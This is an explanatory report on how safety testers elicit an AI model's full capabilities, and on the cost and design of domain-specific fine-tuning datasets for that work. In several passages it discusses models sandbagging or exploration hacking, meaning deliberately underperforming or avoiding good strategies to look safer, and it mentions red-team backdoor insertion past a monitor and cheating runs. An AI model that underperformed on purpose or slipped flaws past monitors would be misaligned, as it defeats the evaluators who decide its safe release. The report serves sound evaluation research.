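# Domain-specific fine-tuning data as a bottleneck in capability elicitation

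## What capability elicitation is and where training data comes in

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task, by prompting it well, giving it tools or training it further. People mostly do this to decide whether a model is safe to release. They want to know if it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and a low test score is weak evidence that it couldn't if a slightly better prompt would have doubled the score.

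Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can bring out skills that prompting misses, but it needs data from the domain being tested. An elicitation dataset consists of examples or graded tasks from one domain, which testers use to train a model before measuring its capability there. A team testing a model's capabilities in biology, cyberattack and AI research may need several of these datasets, each written or checked by people who know the field.

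### The four steps of a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, defines it more strictly as an evaluation that produces an upper bound on how badly particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The essay breaks the work into four steps.

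1. Name the risk. The team picks a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden flaws that let an intruder in later) that a model inserts into company code each month.
2. Choose a proxy task. A proxy task resembles the dangerous activity, or contains easier parts of it, and testers can run it safely. For backdoors, researchers built software problems in which the model tries to slip a flaw past a monitor.
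3. Elicit. Testers look for the highest score the model can reach on the proxy task. In the backdoor case a red team, meaning people who play the attacker, prompted the models to carry out promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate. From the proxy score the team estimates a bound on the original harm.

Biology shows why the second step is unavoidable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers cannot let an amateur build a weapon with a model's help, but they can give the model a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. Testers must address the gap between passing that exam and helping someone build a weapon in the fourth step, because elicitation cannot close it.

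Elicitation matters most when the score is low. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind say these tests are usually meant to support an argument from inability, which is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing and so needs no special safeguards. A high score mostly leads to more testing or more protection. A low score can lead to release, and if the elicitation was careless, that decision is based on a score that is too low.

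### Possessing a capability and exhibiting it

A model exhibits a capability when it performs the task under the test conditions. It possesses the capability if it could perform the task after a feasible change to its prompt, tools or training. Testing with a plain prompt measures only the capabilities the model exhibits.

A model can perform below its actual capability for quite mundane reasons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, lists many in its guidelines for elicitation. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, wrongly report that it cannot use the internet, or do part of the task and suggest that somebody else finish it. A bug in the testing software may also cut off the end of the instructions. Redwood Research adds two causes that are harder to spot. A model that learned from human writing may answer as a person would, when another approach would suit it better. It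 might also sandbag, which means underperforming on purpose to look safer than it is.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets on a test and the score it could reach with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI models, argues that a published claim about a model's capability applies only to one testing configuration unless the testers state how they elicited the model.

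"Possess" is ambiguous, though. Almost any model will learn something new with enough training, so a tester who fine-tunes on a very large set of chemistry problems may have taught the model chemistry rather than uncovered what it already knew. Shah and colleagues address this by defining elicitation as an attempt to find the score that the model would probably reach with about as much added prompting, fine-tuning or computing time as a motivated bad actor would put in. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI law, similarly requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. Under this standard, if the concern is misuse, it doesn't matter whether training revealed the skill or taught it, because the attacker could do either.

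Whether training reveals a skill or teaches it matters if the worry is that the model itself is holding back. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem, because the question becomes what the model would do in deployment with no help from an attacker. We can't find that out from training that simply teaches the skill. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably be trained to misbehave whenever the year 2024 appears in its prompt, but that would not be evidence that it already had the ability.

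Elicitation also has no natural stopping point, because some further improvement is always available. Shah and colleagues leave open how much effort is appropriate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* kept that position in May 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the definition above, in which the evaluation is supposed to give an upper bound on risk, because somebody else may later elicit a higher score. Testers therefore have to add a safety margin or argue that their own effort exceeds any likely attacker's.

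### The methods, and the data each one needs

Prompting is the method that takes the least effort. The tester rewrites the instructions, asks the model to reason step by step, or takes several answers and keeps the best. Scaffolding is the program and tools around a model, such as a command line, a web browser, or a loop that feeds results back so the model can try again. Neither method changes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), so neither needs training data. But both need practice tasks, so METR's guidelines separate a development set, on which testers tune their prompts and tools, from a test set, on which they measure the result.

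Refusals need a different remedy. For internal testing, developers train a helpful-only model, which is a version of a model that complies with requests instead of refusing them on safety grounds. This training is generic, and Redwood Research notes that it is convenient to use the same helpful-only model to evaluate many capabilities. The training will probably remove a general reluctance to do harm, as long as it includes a few dangerous tasks. It is less likely to remove underperformance that the model limits to a few strategically important tasks, because the training may not include those tasks.

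The remaining two methods train the model on the domain itself.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches an already trained model to reproduce demonstrations. A demonstration is a worked example of a task done well, such as a complete laboratory plan or a full record of someone breaking into a practice network. Training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated text more probable. The method is expensive and limited because someone has to be able to do the task before anyone can demonstrate it. A model trained to copy a mediocre expert will look mediocre. Redwood Research also warns that human strategies may suit a model poorly, since it can work in ways that no person would choose.

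Reinforcement learning is meant to work without demonstrations. The model produces its own attempts, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The data here consists of tasks and a way to grade them. Grading takes little effort when a program can check the answer, for example by testing whether code runs. When only a specialist can tell good work from bad, the specialist has to spend time on grading. The method also requires the model to produce good attempts occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. A model could in principle avoid promising strategies on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking. To counter this, Redwood Research suggests that people propose strategies and, where performance stays suspiciously poor, write substitute actions for the model to imitate, so reinforcement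 learning may still need some demonstrations.

Both kinds of training assume that a model that would underperform on the test set also underperforms on the training set, because training can correct only the underperformance that shows up on the training tasks. Much of the dispute over domain-specific datasets is about this assumption. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. Suppose the task of colluding with other models falls in the test half, and the model does badly on it. It may lack the skill, or it may be sandbagging only on collusion, and training on the other five tasks can't show which. The more the training tasks differ from the test tasks, the weaker the assurance that a low score reflects a lack of skill.

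### Measuring how much elicitation achieved

A common way to express the result is the recovered gap, the share of the initial shortfall that elicitation removed:

recovered gap = (score after elicitation − starting score) / (ceiling − starting score)

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of chemistry problems with a plain prompt and 50% after fine-tuning, and its ceiling is 60%. The elicitation gap was initially 40 percentage points. Fine-tuning closed 30 of those points, or 75% of the gap, and left 10.

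The ceiling is hard to determine. Researchers know it for certain only when they have built the hidden skill themselves, as with password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. For an ordinary model, they have to use an estimate, such as the best score anyone has obtained so far, and an estimate that is too low makes the method look more effective than it is. If the true ceiling in the example were 80%, the same fine-tuning would have recovered only half the gap. A team can also make the wrong decision when fine-tuning recovers a large share of the gap. With a danger threshold of 55%, the team that measured 50% would pass a model whose real ability is 60%.

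### Why the data might be a bottleneck

The case that domain-specific data holds back capability testing rests on three claims, and it needs all of them.

The first is that the data is expensive to make. Redwood Research says this about demonstrations, and worries that the few a developer can afford may not be enough. A person might spend a week constructing or judging an action that an AI agent produces in five minutes. Qualified people are also scarce. The Code of Practice lists a doctorate relevant to the risk, a published test method, or three years' work in the field as signs of a suitable evaluator.

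The second claim is that the data may not transfer, meaning that training on data from one domain may not improve performance in another. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes current elicitation methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks". That remark is mainly about prompts, tools and scaffolds, so it supports the claim about training data only by analogy. The expectation dates back to at least late 2023, when OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* explained that it grouped risks as it did partly because fine-tuning or other domain-specific enhancements might elicit capabilities better.

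Third, there are many domains to test. The Code of Practice names four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds AI research and development to the abilities that testers need to elicit, and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Each area also covers several kinds of work. OpenAI's evaluations for biological weapons alone span five stages, from ideation to release, and a demonstration of acquiring materials may help little with growing a culture.

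The problem would be smaller if any one of the claims were false. If a biologist could write enough examples in an afternoon, having to cover many domains would only be an inconvenience. One good dataset might be enough for every domain if training on cyberattack tasks also elicited skill in biology.

### Who has to deal with it

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments on capability elicitation in seven of the twelve company safety policies then in existence. Companies have published less about how they carry out elicitation, though they may do more than they report. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for their leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described extra computing time, tools and scaffolds, while Meta,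 xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are marked "Not Mentioned". The closest thing to domain training in the comparison is OpenAI's custom post-training, for which the example is a helpful-only model.

Government institutes and outside evaluators do the same job with less access. The UK institute researches elicitation for cyberattack, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, and has to apply that research to models other people built. The Code of Practice tells developers to give evaluators, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which have to cover design, debugging, testing and analysis. That is not long if the team must also find specialists and commission a dataset.

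Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make this more urgent. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can control who fine-tunes it, monitor how people use it, and test it again when elicitation methods improve. Once the weights are public, anyone with a suitable dataset can train the model on a dangerous task, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the release of weights is accordingly the case in which testers should fine-tune. Testers have to guess what data someone else might assemble later, and that person may have better training methods than exist at the time of the test. Redwood Research doubts that any developer's red team can represent the whole machine-learning research community. OpenAI tried to anticipate such an attacker by fine-tuning its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for biology and cybersecurity, and METR (2025) reviewed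 the method as an outside organization.

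## Deciding whether a task needs its own training data

When a model fails a task, the team testing it doesn't yet know whether a training dataset would help. The cause may be a missing tool or a badly worded prompt, and then paying an expert such as a chemist to write examples would waste money. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines suggest fixing the inexpensive problems first, then reading the remaining failures to decide whether the task needs its own data.

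### METR's procedure

The guidelines belong to a larger evaluation protocol, in which METR advises teams to write extra tasks for a training set, separate from the development set and the test set. A team can then train the model without fitting it to the quirks of the development tasks. The work goes in this order:

1. Basic elicitation. The team fine-tunes the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. It gives the model at least a command line, room to reason step by step, and a way to handle tasks too long for its context (the text it can take in at once). If several versions of the model exist, the team uses the one that scores highest.
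2. Work on the development set. Testers run the tasks, find the most important causes of failure and try to remove them with training or better tools.
3. Sorting. Testers class each remaining failure as spurious, real or a tradeoff. They can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major cause. They can also stop after the five biggest causes if new ones keep turning up.
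4. Measurement on the test set. Testers read every run that fell short of full marks and write down why. They repair spurious failures and rerun the task, or simply count the run as a success. Real failures stay in the score.

The last step means that the final score can include tasks the model did not complete, because METR wants to estimate what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work without making the evaluator do all of it. To limit abuse, METR treats it as evidence of gaming if excluding or rerunning tasks noticeably lowers the total. A development score far above the test score suggests overfitting.

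### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability. For example, an agent may submit its answer without checking it, even though it has used only a fraction of its token budget (the amount of text it may read and write). Some fine-tuning would fix this, and so would a scaffold that shows the remaining budget and reminds the agent to check. METR's rule of thumb is that an attentive person with no expertise in the field could spot and correct a spurious failure.

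A real failure has no obvious fix, and nobody knows in advance whether the model could easily learn what it lacks. METR gives the example of a model that reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept.

When a failure involves a tradeoff, it is easy to fix on the task at hand, but the fix may hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry would help on this task but cause careless mistakes on another.

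METR expects the fix for a spurious failure to work on nearly all other tasks. A reminder to check the answer is as useful in chemistry as in programming, so any training data it requires can be generic, and the team only has to produce it once. Real failures often come from the domain itself, and METR's list of them includes missing expertise and misunderstood technical topics. For a tradeoff, the right balance depends on the task, so examples from other tasks may teach the wrong balance.

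When a model fails because it lacks facts, such as today's date or how the tools work, METR treats the failure as spurious if one paragraph added to every prompt would supply them, and as real if each task needs different facts.

A real failure doesn't always justify building a dataset, though. The model may be too weak to learn the skill even from as many examples as developers could practically collect, or it may need a tool that nobody has built. Changing the scaffold also fixes some tradeoffs. METR lets testers patch a tradeoff by hand at test time, or fix it on the development set and accept any remaining failures.

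### How well the scheme has held up

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or tested experimentally whether the three kinds of failure are distinct and respond to fixes as expected. No one seems to have published an experiment that tests this directly by collecting data for each kind of failure and checking which fixes carry over to other domains.

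The closest evidence comes from a companion experiment in which METR (2024) measured how much each stage of elicitation added. The experiment used 195 tasks from 12 families, including programming, server repair and question answering. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of them. A later version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools, solved 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

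This is a fairly good reason to do the generic training first. But METR did not fine-tune the model to imitate human demonstrations, so the experiment can't show how much domain data would have added. The tasks were also close to what OpenAI had probably already trained for, and METR thought there might be more room for improvement on dangerous tasks. The raw model's result is another weak point in the comparison, since METR spent only a day or two on its prompts.

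Later work supports reading transcripts more than it supports the three categories. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that shortcuts and faulty benchmarks can raise or lower a pass-or-fail score. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes work at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the point most relevant to datasets, that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

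How testers classify runs can also change the result greatly. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol estimated its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The guidelines mostly cover doubtful failures rather than doubtful successes like these, but both require the same sort of judgement.

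### When prompting is enough, and when fine-tuning is

Reading transcripts works less well if the model may be underperforming on purpose, because a deliberate mistake can look like a real failure. Redwood Research's essay sets out two arguments that a developer could use in this situation. One says that prompting a helpful-only model is enough, which would make domain data unnecessary. It has three premises:

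- The developer has listed all the plausible ways in which the model might underperform when prompted.
- Helpful-only training removes most of them.
- The ones that remain, chiefly underperformance confined to a few important tasks, are unlikely.

When Redwood Research published the essay, it thought that models could not yet underperform selectively in this way, and that a developer who could show this would probably not need capability-specific fine-tuning. That judgement was about the models of the time, so a team with a newer model has to make the case again, for instance by checking that the model's scores fit the trend from earlier models and that it doesn't fail tasks that should be easy for it.

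The other argument says that fine-tuning on the capability itself is enough. It also needs three things to be true:

- If the model would underperform on the test set, it also does so on the training set.
- The training signal penalises underperformance. Demonstrations must be at least as good as the model's own best work, or graders must be able to recognise when it is holding back.
- Where the signal penalises underperformance, training removes it.

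The first and third premises can fail when the dataset is small. For the third, Redwood Research expects a few examples might be enough to remove deliberate underperformance, because "do your best" is a simple rule to learn, though even those few may cost more than a developer can afford.

The first premise is the weak point in Redwood Research's example of ten tasks split at random into two halves. Ten tasks are too few to ensure that every kind in the test half also appears in training. A single collusion task has a 50% chance of landing in the test half, leaving none in training. With two collusion tasks, the chance that both land in the test half is 22%, and with three it is 8%. So a team worried about collusion should write more collusion tasks, since adding other dangerous tasks to both halves would not change the 50% chance.

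Deliberately putting the collusion task in the training half might simply teach the skill. Making the training tasks less like the test tasks weakens the first premise again. No split seems to avoid both problems.

Both arguments are about what the model would do by itself. For outside attackers, Redwood Research suggests comparing the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than the lone terrorists it stands in for. In this case, the testers have to fine-tune the model if the attackers could do so.

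### What a prompt can replace

Before commissioning demonstrations, a team can ask an expert to write down how to do the task. The prompt can describe the task, show examples of it, or both. Researchers call learning from such a prompt in-context learning.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measured how many examples a description is worth, using an artificial problem in which both can be counted exactly. The task is a hidden list of d numbers, used as weights in a formula that turns inputs into an output. Each example shows one set of inputs and its slightly noisy output. A description gives an estimate of the hidden numbers with precision c, where a higher c means a more specific description. The description's value is the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by the same amount.

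Suppose the description is certainly about the right task and the predictor knows almost nothing else. The expected squared error with the description and no examples is d/c. With t examples and no description, it is d/(t − d − 1). The two are equal when

t = c + d + 1

With five hidden numbers and a precision of 100, the description is therefore worth about 106 examples.

The description is worth much less if it might be wrong. With a 10% chance that it belongs to some other task, the same description is worth only 4.7 examples, because an ideal predictor can't tell from the prompt whether it is wrong and has to hedge. More detail barely helps, since raising the precision from 1 to 100 increases the value only from 4.1 examples to 4.7. Examples do help, because they let the predictor check the description. After 100 examples, the description is worth a further 83.5. An accurate description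 that covers only three of the five numbers also starts low, at 3.2 examples, and rises to 44.0 after 100 examples.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested six language models on a simpler problem, estimating a hidden average from a few noisy numbers and a sentence about where the average probably lies. An ideal predictor got 34.6 examples' worth of information from the most precise sentence. The five models tested without step-by-step reasoning each got less than a third of that. With reasoning, four of the six predicted almost as well as the ideal. The same held when the prompt gave a 10% chance that the sentence was wrong. The ideal predictor then got 5.0 examples' worth of information, and GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched it with reasoning but got about 1 without it.

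Testers should therefore try written instructions with reasoning switched on before deciding that they don't work, and should add a few examples when the instructions might be wrong. The figure of 106 should not be applied to laboratory work, where nobody can state how precise an expert's advice is. The examples were also in the prompt, so the experiment did not measure how many fine-tuning demonstrations a description could replace.

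All of this assumes that the expert can put the skill into words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho et al., 2026) tested how far that holds for 1,270 concepts used to judge texts such as jokes, peer reviews and patents. One model labelled texts according to a prompt, for example by marking whether each joke ended with a surprise. A second model tried to infer the prompt from the labelled texts. The researchers then used both prompts to label new texts and measured how well the labels matched. They repeated this with pairs drawn from 14 models of increasing capability, after searching for the best wording of each prompt.

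For 321 concepts, the match had already reached the level set by simple rules that a program can check. For another 884, it was still improving as models became more capable. For the remaining 65, about 5%, it levelled off below that standard. Concepts that depend on a short passage, such as how a joke is set up, were the easiest to convey. Many of the 65 depend on knowing a community or an audience, such as whether a comic's voice is consistent.

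Adding examples to the prompt mostly didn't help where words alone had failed. Spangher and colleagues added four labelled examples to the prompts for 449 concepts. With the two models that benefited, the average gain was 0.006 bits of information, well below the measurement noise of about 0.054 bits. Only four concepts improved clearly with both models, about as many as expected by chance. Showing the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help with the 65 hard concepts either.

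People can often judge these concepts consistently. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or well on 76% of those. An expert might therefore be able to grade a model's attempts reliably without being able to write useful instructions, which is a reason to consider training with a grader. This isn't evidence that the training would work, because general post-training helped the models very little on the hard concepts and the researchers did not fine-tune a model on any one of them. The concepts also came mostly from writing and reviewing, so the 5% figure may be quite different for laboratory skills.

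A team that already has good examples may be able to reuse them without training. *ELICIT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of a model's internal activity, saved while the model processed prompts that each contained 16 examples of a task. When a new question came in, a small classifier looked for a similar task in the library, and the system added the saved activity back into the model's processing. Across 20 tasks and four models, this improved average performance by 11.4% over asking the question with no examples. With a library of mathematics alone, a Mistral model's mathematics score rose from 2.6% to 21.3%. Each stored task still needs examples, and the activity has to be saved separately for each model, so the library saves effort mainly when the same tasks come up repeatedly.

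### A decision procedure, applied to an invented task

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can work out why a protein purification failed from the laboratory notebook and instrument readings. The team has 60 old cases with known causes and puts 20 each into the training, development and test sets. The model's developer has promised extra safeguards if the model can solve 16 out of 20 cases. After basic elicitation, the model solves 5 of the 20 development cases.

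1. Fix the spurious failures. In four cases the model lists possible causes and asks the user to choose one. In two more, the program that opens the instrument's files crashes. A line in the prompt and a bug fix bring the score to 11, with no help from a biochemist.
2. Try a description with a few examples. In six of the nine remaining cases the model misreads the chromatogram, the trace that shows when each substance left the purification column. A biochemist spends an afternoon writing a guide and adds four worked cases from the training set. With reasoning switched on, the model now solves three of the six, for a total of 14.
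3. Adjust the tradeoffs for this task. In the other three cases the model reads the whole notebook so carefully that it runs out of budget. An instruction to start from the last page fixes one of them and brings the total to 15. The other two turn on details recorded early in the notebook, so the model would have to learn when to skim.
4. Ask whether a higher score could change the decision. At 16 or more the safeguards would already be due, and the team could skip the dataset. At 15 out of 20, one lucky or unlucky case decides the matter, so the team cannot say that the model is below the threshold. Training is worth paying for here. It would also be necessary at a lower score if likely attackers could fine-tune the model themselves.
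5. Collect data for the failures that remain. The training set has only one chromatogram of the kind the model misreads, so the biochemist finds or writes more. For traces that the biochemist can judge but not explain, the team has the model make attempts and pays for grading. It then fine-tunes the model and runs the test set, repairing any crashes and leaving the misread chromatograms in the score.

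## Building a dataset for one domain and what it costs

The biochemist in the purification example started with 60 old cases. A team without existing cases has to commission new ones, and most of the cost is experts' time. The best-documented costs come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for testing models. These costs are a fair guide to the price of training data, because a test question with a worked answer can also be used as a training example.

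### Describing the skill and writing the tasks

The team first writes down the skill it wants to test and the threat behind it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives a sample description. The threat is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The need for specialised laboratory technique would probably stop many such groups, so the test measures whether the model gives doctoral-level advice on technique. A narrow description saves money because experts don't spend time on tasks that are irrelevant to the decision.

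The price of a task then depends mainly on its length. GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is at the short end. Its creator, David Rein, explained the costs in a 2024 essay for NYU. The project cost about $120,000, excluding Rein's salary, and paid experts almost $100 an hour. Writing a question took roughly 30 minutes. Two experts then spent 15 minutes each checking it, and three people from outside the field spent 20 minutes each trying to answer it. Each question therefore took two hours of work, or about $200.

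The 1,320 tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI collected from 44 occupations, are among the longest to complete, taking an expert seven hours on average. Professionals based each task on work they had done. Times vary more in mathematics. Epoch AI estimates on its page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a set of 338 expert-written problems, that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes a contributor's account, describes the job as inventing problems that a professional mathematician might work on or hand to an advanced postdoc.

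Buying existing tasks costs less than making new ones. In an undated call for software with extremely tricky bugs, METR offered $60 an hour or $200 per example, whichever was greater, and expected to want 10 to 30 examples.

Hourly rates differ widely by country and profession. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese legal dataset, paid undergraduates $7 an hour and experts with law degrees $15. *KoBLEX* (2025) paid Korean legal experts about $75 each to revise 20 items and evaluate 60, which took two and a half hours. *PLawBench* (2026) paid Chinese lawyers and doctoral candidates a little over 100 yuan (about $14) per question, and each item took three hours. *ResearchQA* (2025) paid doctoral students $25 an hour to check questions in their own fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) paid participants who could program $50 an hour and experts who could not $28 an hour.

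Finding the experts also takes time. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes, paid the good ones to take a test of one to two hours, and later dropped people who underperformed. Rein found that people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and don't need the extra income, so a project has to appeal to their interest in the work. Raising the hourly rate may therefore not attract many more of them.

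### Getting demonstrations or a grader

A demonstration requires someone to finish the task, and the team usually pays for failed attempts too. The best evidence comes from METR's human baselines, which are timed attempts by skilled people at the tasks METR gives to AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. The other tasks take seconds, so nearly all the hours went into the longer ones, or almost nine hours per success.

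METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement probably from the winter of 2024–25, offered $100 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour for finishing tasks and for finishing fastest. Nine hours of work would cost about $900 before bonuses. METR wanted to measure how long the tasks took, but it also recorded the contractors' screens to catch cheating, and a team could turn similar recordings into demonstrations for fine-tuning.

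The cost rises with the length of the task. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave METR's minimum pay as $50 an hour in April 2026, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to make the time. Better attempts cost more. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with experts at designing experiments, paid each of 24 experts for 4 to 16 hours of background reading per task before the attempt. At least two experts tried each task, and the best result became the baseline.

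Time is a limit as well as money. In replies to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from April 2026, METR staff said the baselines had taken several researcher-years and were still incomplete. They had also worked with Epoch AI on a set of longer tasks, and models seemed to solve part of it before it was finished. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even its expanded task suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve most of it. Demonstrations can also become outdated once models do the task better than the people who recorded them.

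A team that relies on human graders instead of demonstrations has to keep paying for their time. In GDPval, an expert took over an hour to compare two pieces of work, and OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks. That is about 2,000 expert hours for every model tested. Reinforcement learning can require far more grading than a test.

Patwardhan and colleagues therefore trained a model to do the comparisons, though they don't consider it a full substitute for the experts. Its judgments matched the experts' 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Using it for training would be riskier than using it for testing, because the model being trained can learn to produce outputs that the grader wrongly rates highly.

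### Checking quality

Expert-written questions contain many mistakes. When GPQA's experts answered one another's questions, they agreed with the question's author 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert answering had clearly made a mistake, which brings agreement to 74% and leaves up to 26% of the questions suspect. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By 12 June, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. According to Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark, drew on more than 1,000 experts and $500,000 in prizes. Researchers at FutureHouse later judged about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

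Errors in a test set lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 30% to 63% on a test where only 74% of the questions have a sound answer. The model has gained 33 of the 44 available points, or 75% of the gap. A team that assumed a ceiling of 100% would calculate 33/70, or 47%, and might spend money pursuing unattainable points. Errors in a training set do more direct harm, because wrong demonstrations teach the model mistakes and wrong answer keys penalise correct attempts.

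Repeated review is the usual remedy. Each GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, with an average of five. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), four doctoral students rated how clearly a sample of problems was stated. The 138 reviews cost $26 each, or about $3,600 in total, but rating a problem's clarity takes less work than solving it.

Reviewers should also check the prompt against the marking scheme. In one virology task in the biology study, the instructions for human participants left out a section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria, so the researchers had to score participants on the other seven.

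Stanford AI Lab describes a way to reduce the expert time needed to find flawed questions. It uses statistics on how different models answer each question to flag unusual ones. A language model reviews these first, and experts review those that remain. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions flagged for experts had real flaws. A team with a new dataset would first need to collect answers from several models.

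### Keeping training and test items apart

Leakage happens when a model trains on test items, or on items so similar that it can answer the test from memory, so its score partly measures memorization.

Suppose a model solves 20% of a test before fine-tuning and would solve 40% of fresh questions afterwards, with a ceiling of 60%. Fine-tuning has recovered half the gap. Suppose also that a quarter of the test items have leaked into the training set and the model gets all of those right. Its score is 25% + (75% × 40%) = 55%, so fine-tuning appears to have recovered 87.5% of the gap. The team would conclude that elicitation was nearly complete and stop work with half the gap still open. This makes an inflated score harmful even in a safety test, where it might seem to err towards caution.

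Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but near-duplicates are harder to spot. One expert may write six questions from the same paper or vary the same laboratory fault several times. METR groups similar tasks into families, since a model that solves one member tends to solve the others. Assigning whole families to either training or test before anyone writes variations prevents most leakage of near-duplicates between the two sets.

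The argument that fine-tuning removes deliberate underperformance is strongest when training tasks resemble test tasks, which is in tension with keeping the two sets separate. A reasonable compromise is for both sets to cover the same skills but draw their cases from different sources.

A test can also leak before the team does anything, if it is on the internet when a developer collects its training data. METR withholds most of its tasks for this reason, and Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems. But outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes, and they have to trust whoever holds it. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

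### Checking coverage before training

A dataset can be accurate and well separated and still lack examples of a skill the team cares about. For *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of financial research, organisers compared the mix of questions with a target mix while more than 50 finance professionals were still writing them. They assigned writers to fill the gaps and cut questions on topics that had too many. This takes little extra work if every item has a topic label from the start.

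*Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents GoalCover, a system that automates the check in four steps.

1. A language model questions the user about the goal, for instance which medical specialties matter, and breaks the goal into separate subgoals such as "cardiology expertise".
2. Another model scores every training example against every subgoal, from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (a direct demonstration of the skill), and explains each score.
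3. The system averages the scores for each subgoal. If an average is below a chosen threshold, it collects the explanations from low-scoring examples and summarises what is missing.
4. It recommends what to add, and can generate some examples itself.

The researchers tested it by deliberately creating gaps in datasets of medical questions, summaries of US bills and programming tasks. They removed examples that contained certain keywords, such as "cardiac" or "ECG", which should lower the score for the matching subgoal and leave the others unchanged. The matching subgoal's score fell the most in all six trials. The paper reports average falls of 25.6% for the matching subgoals and 2.1% for the others, although the six matching results in its table average 32%. Much of that 32% average comes from one result, a 91% fall in healthcare terminology after health bills were removed.

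The trials are weaker evidence than they seem, because removing every example that mentions the heart is bound to lower the average score for cardiology. They mainly show that the scoring model can identify topics. The researchers also supplied the subgoals themselves, so the trials did not test the question-and-answer step.

Averages can also mislead. When the researchers removed bills about money, the average healthcare score rose by 21%, even though they had added no healthcare examples. The average depends on the mix of the dataset, but a model may need a certain number of good examples regardless of what else the dataset contains. A team should therefore also count the examples that score highly on each subgoal.

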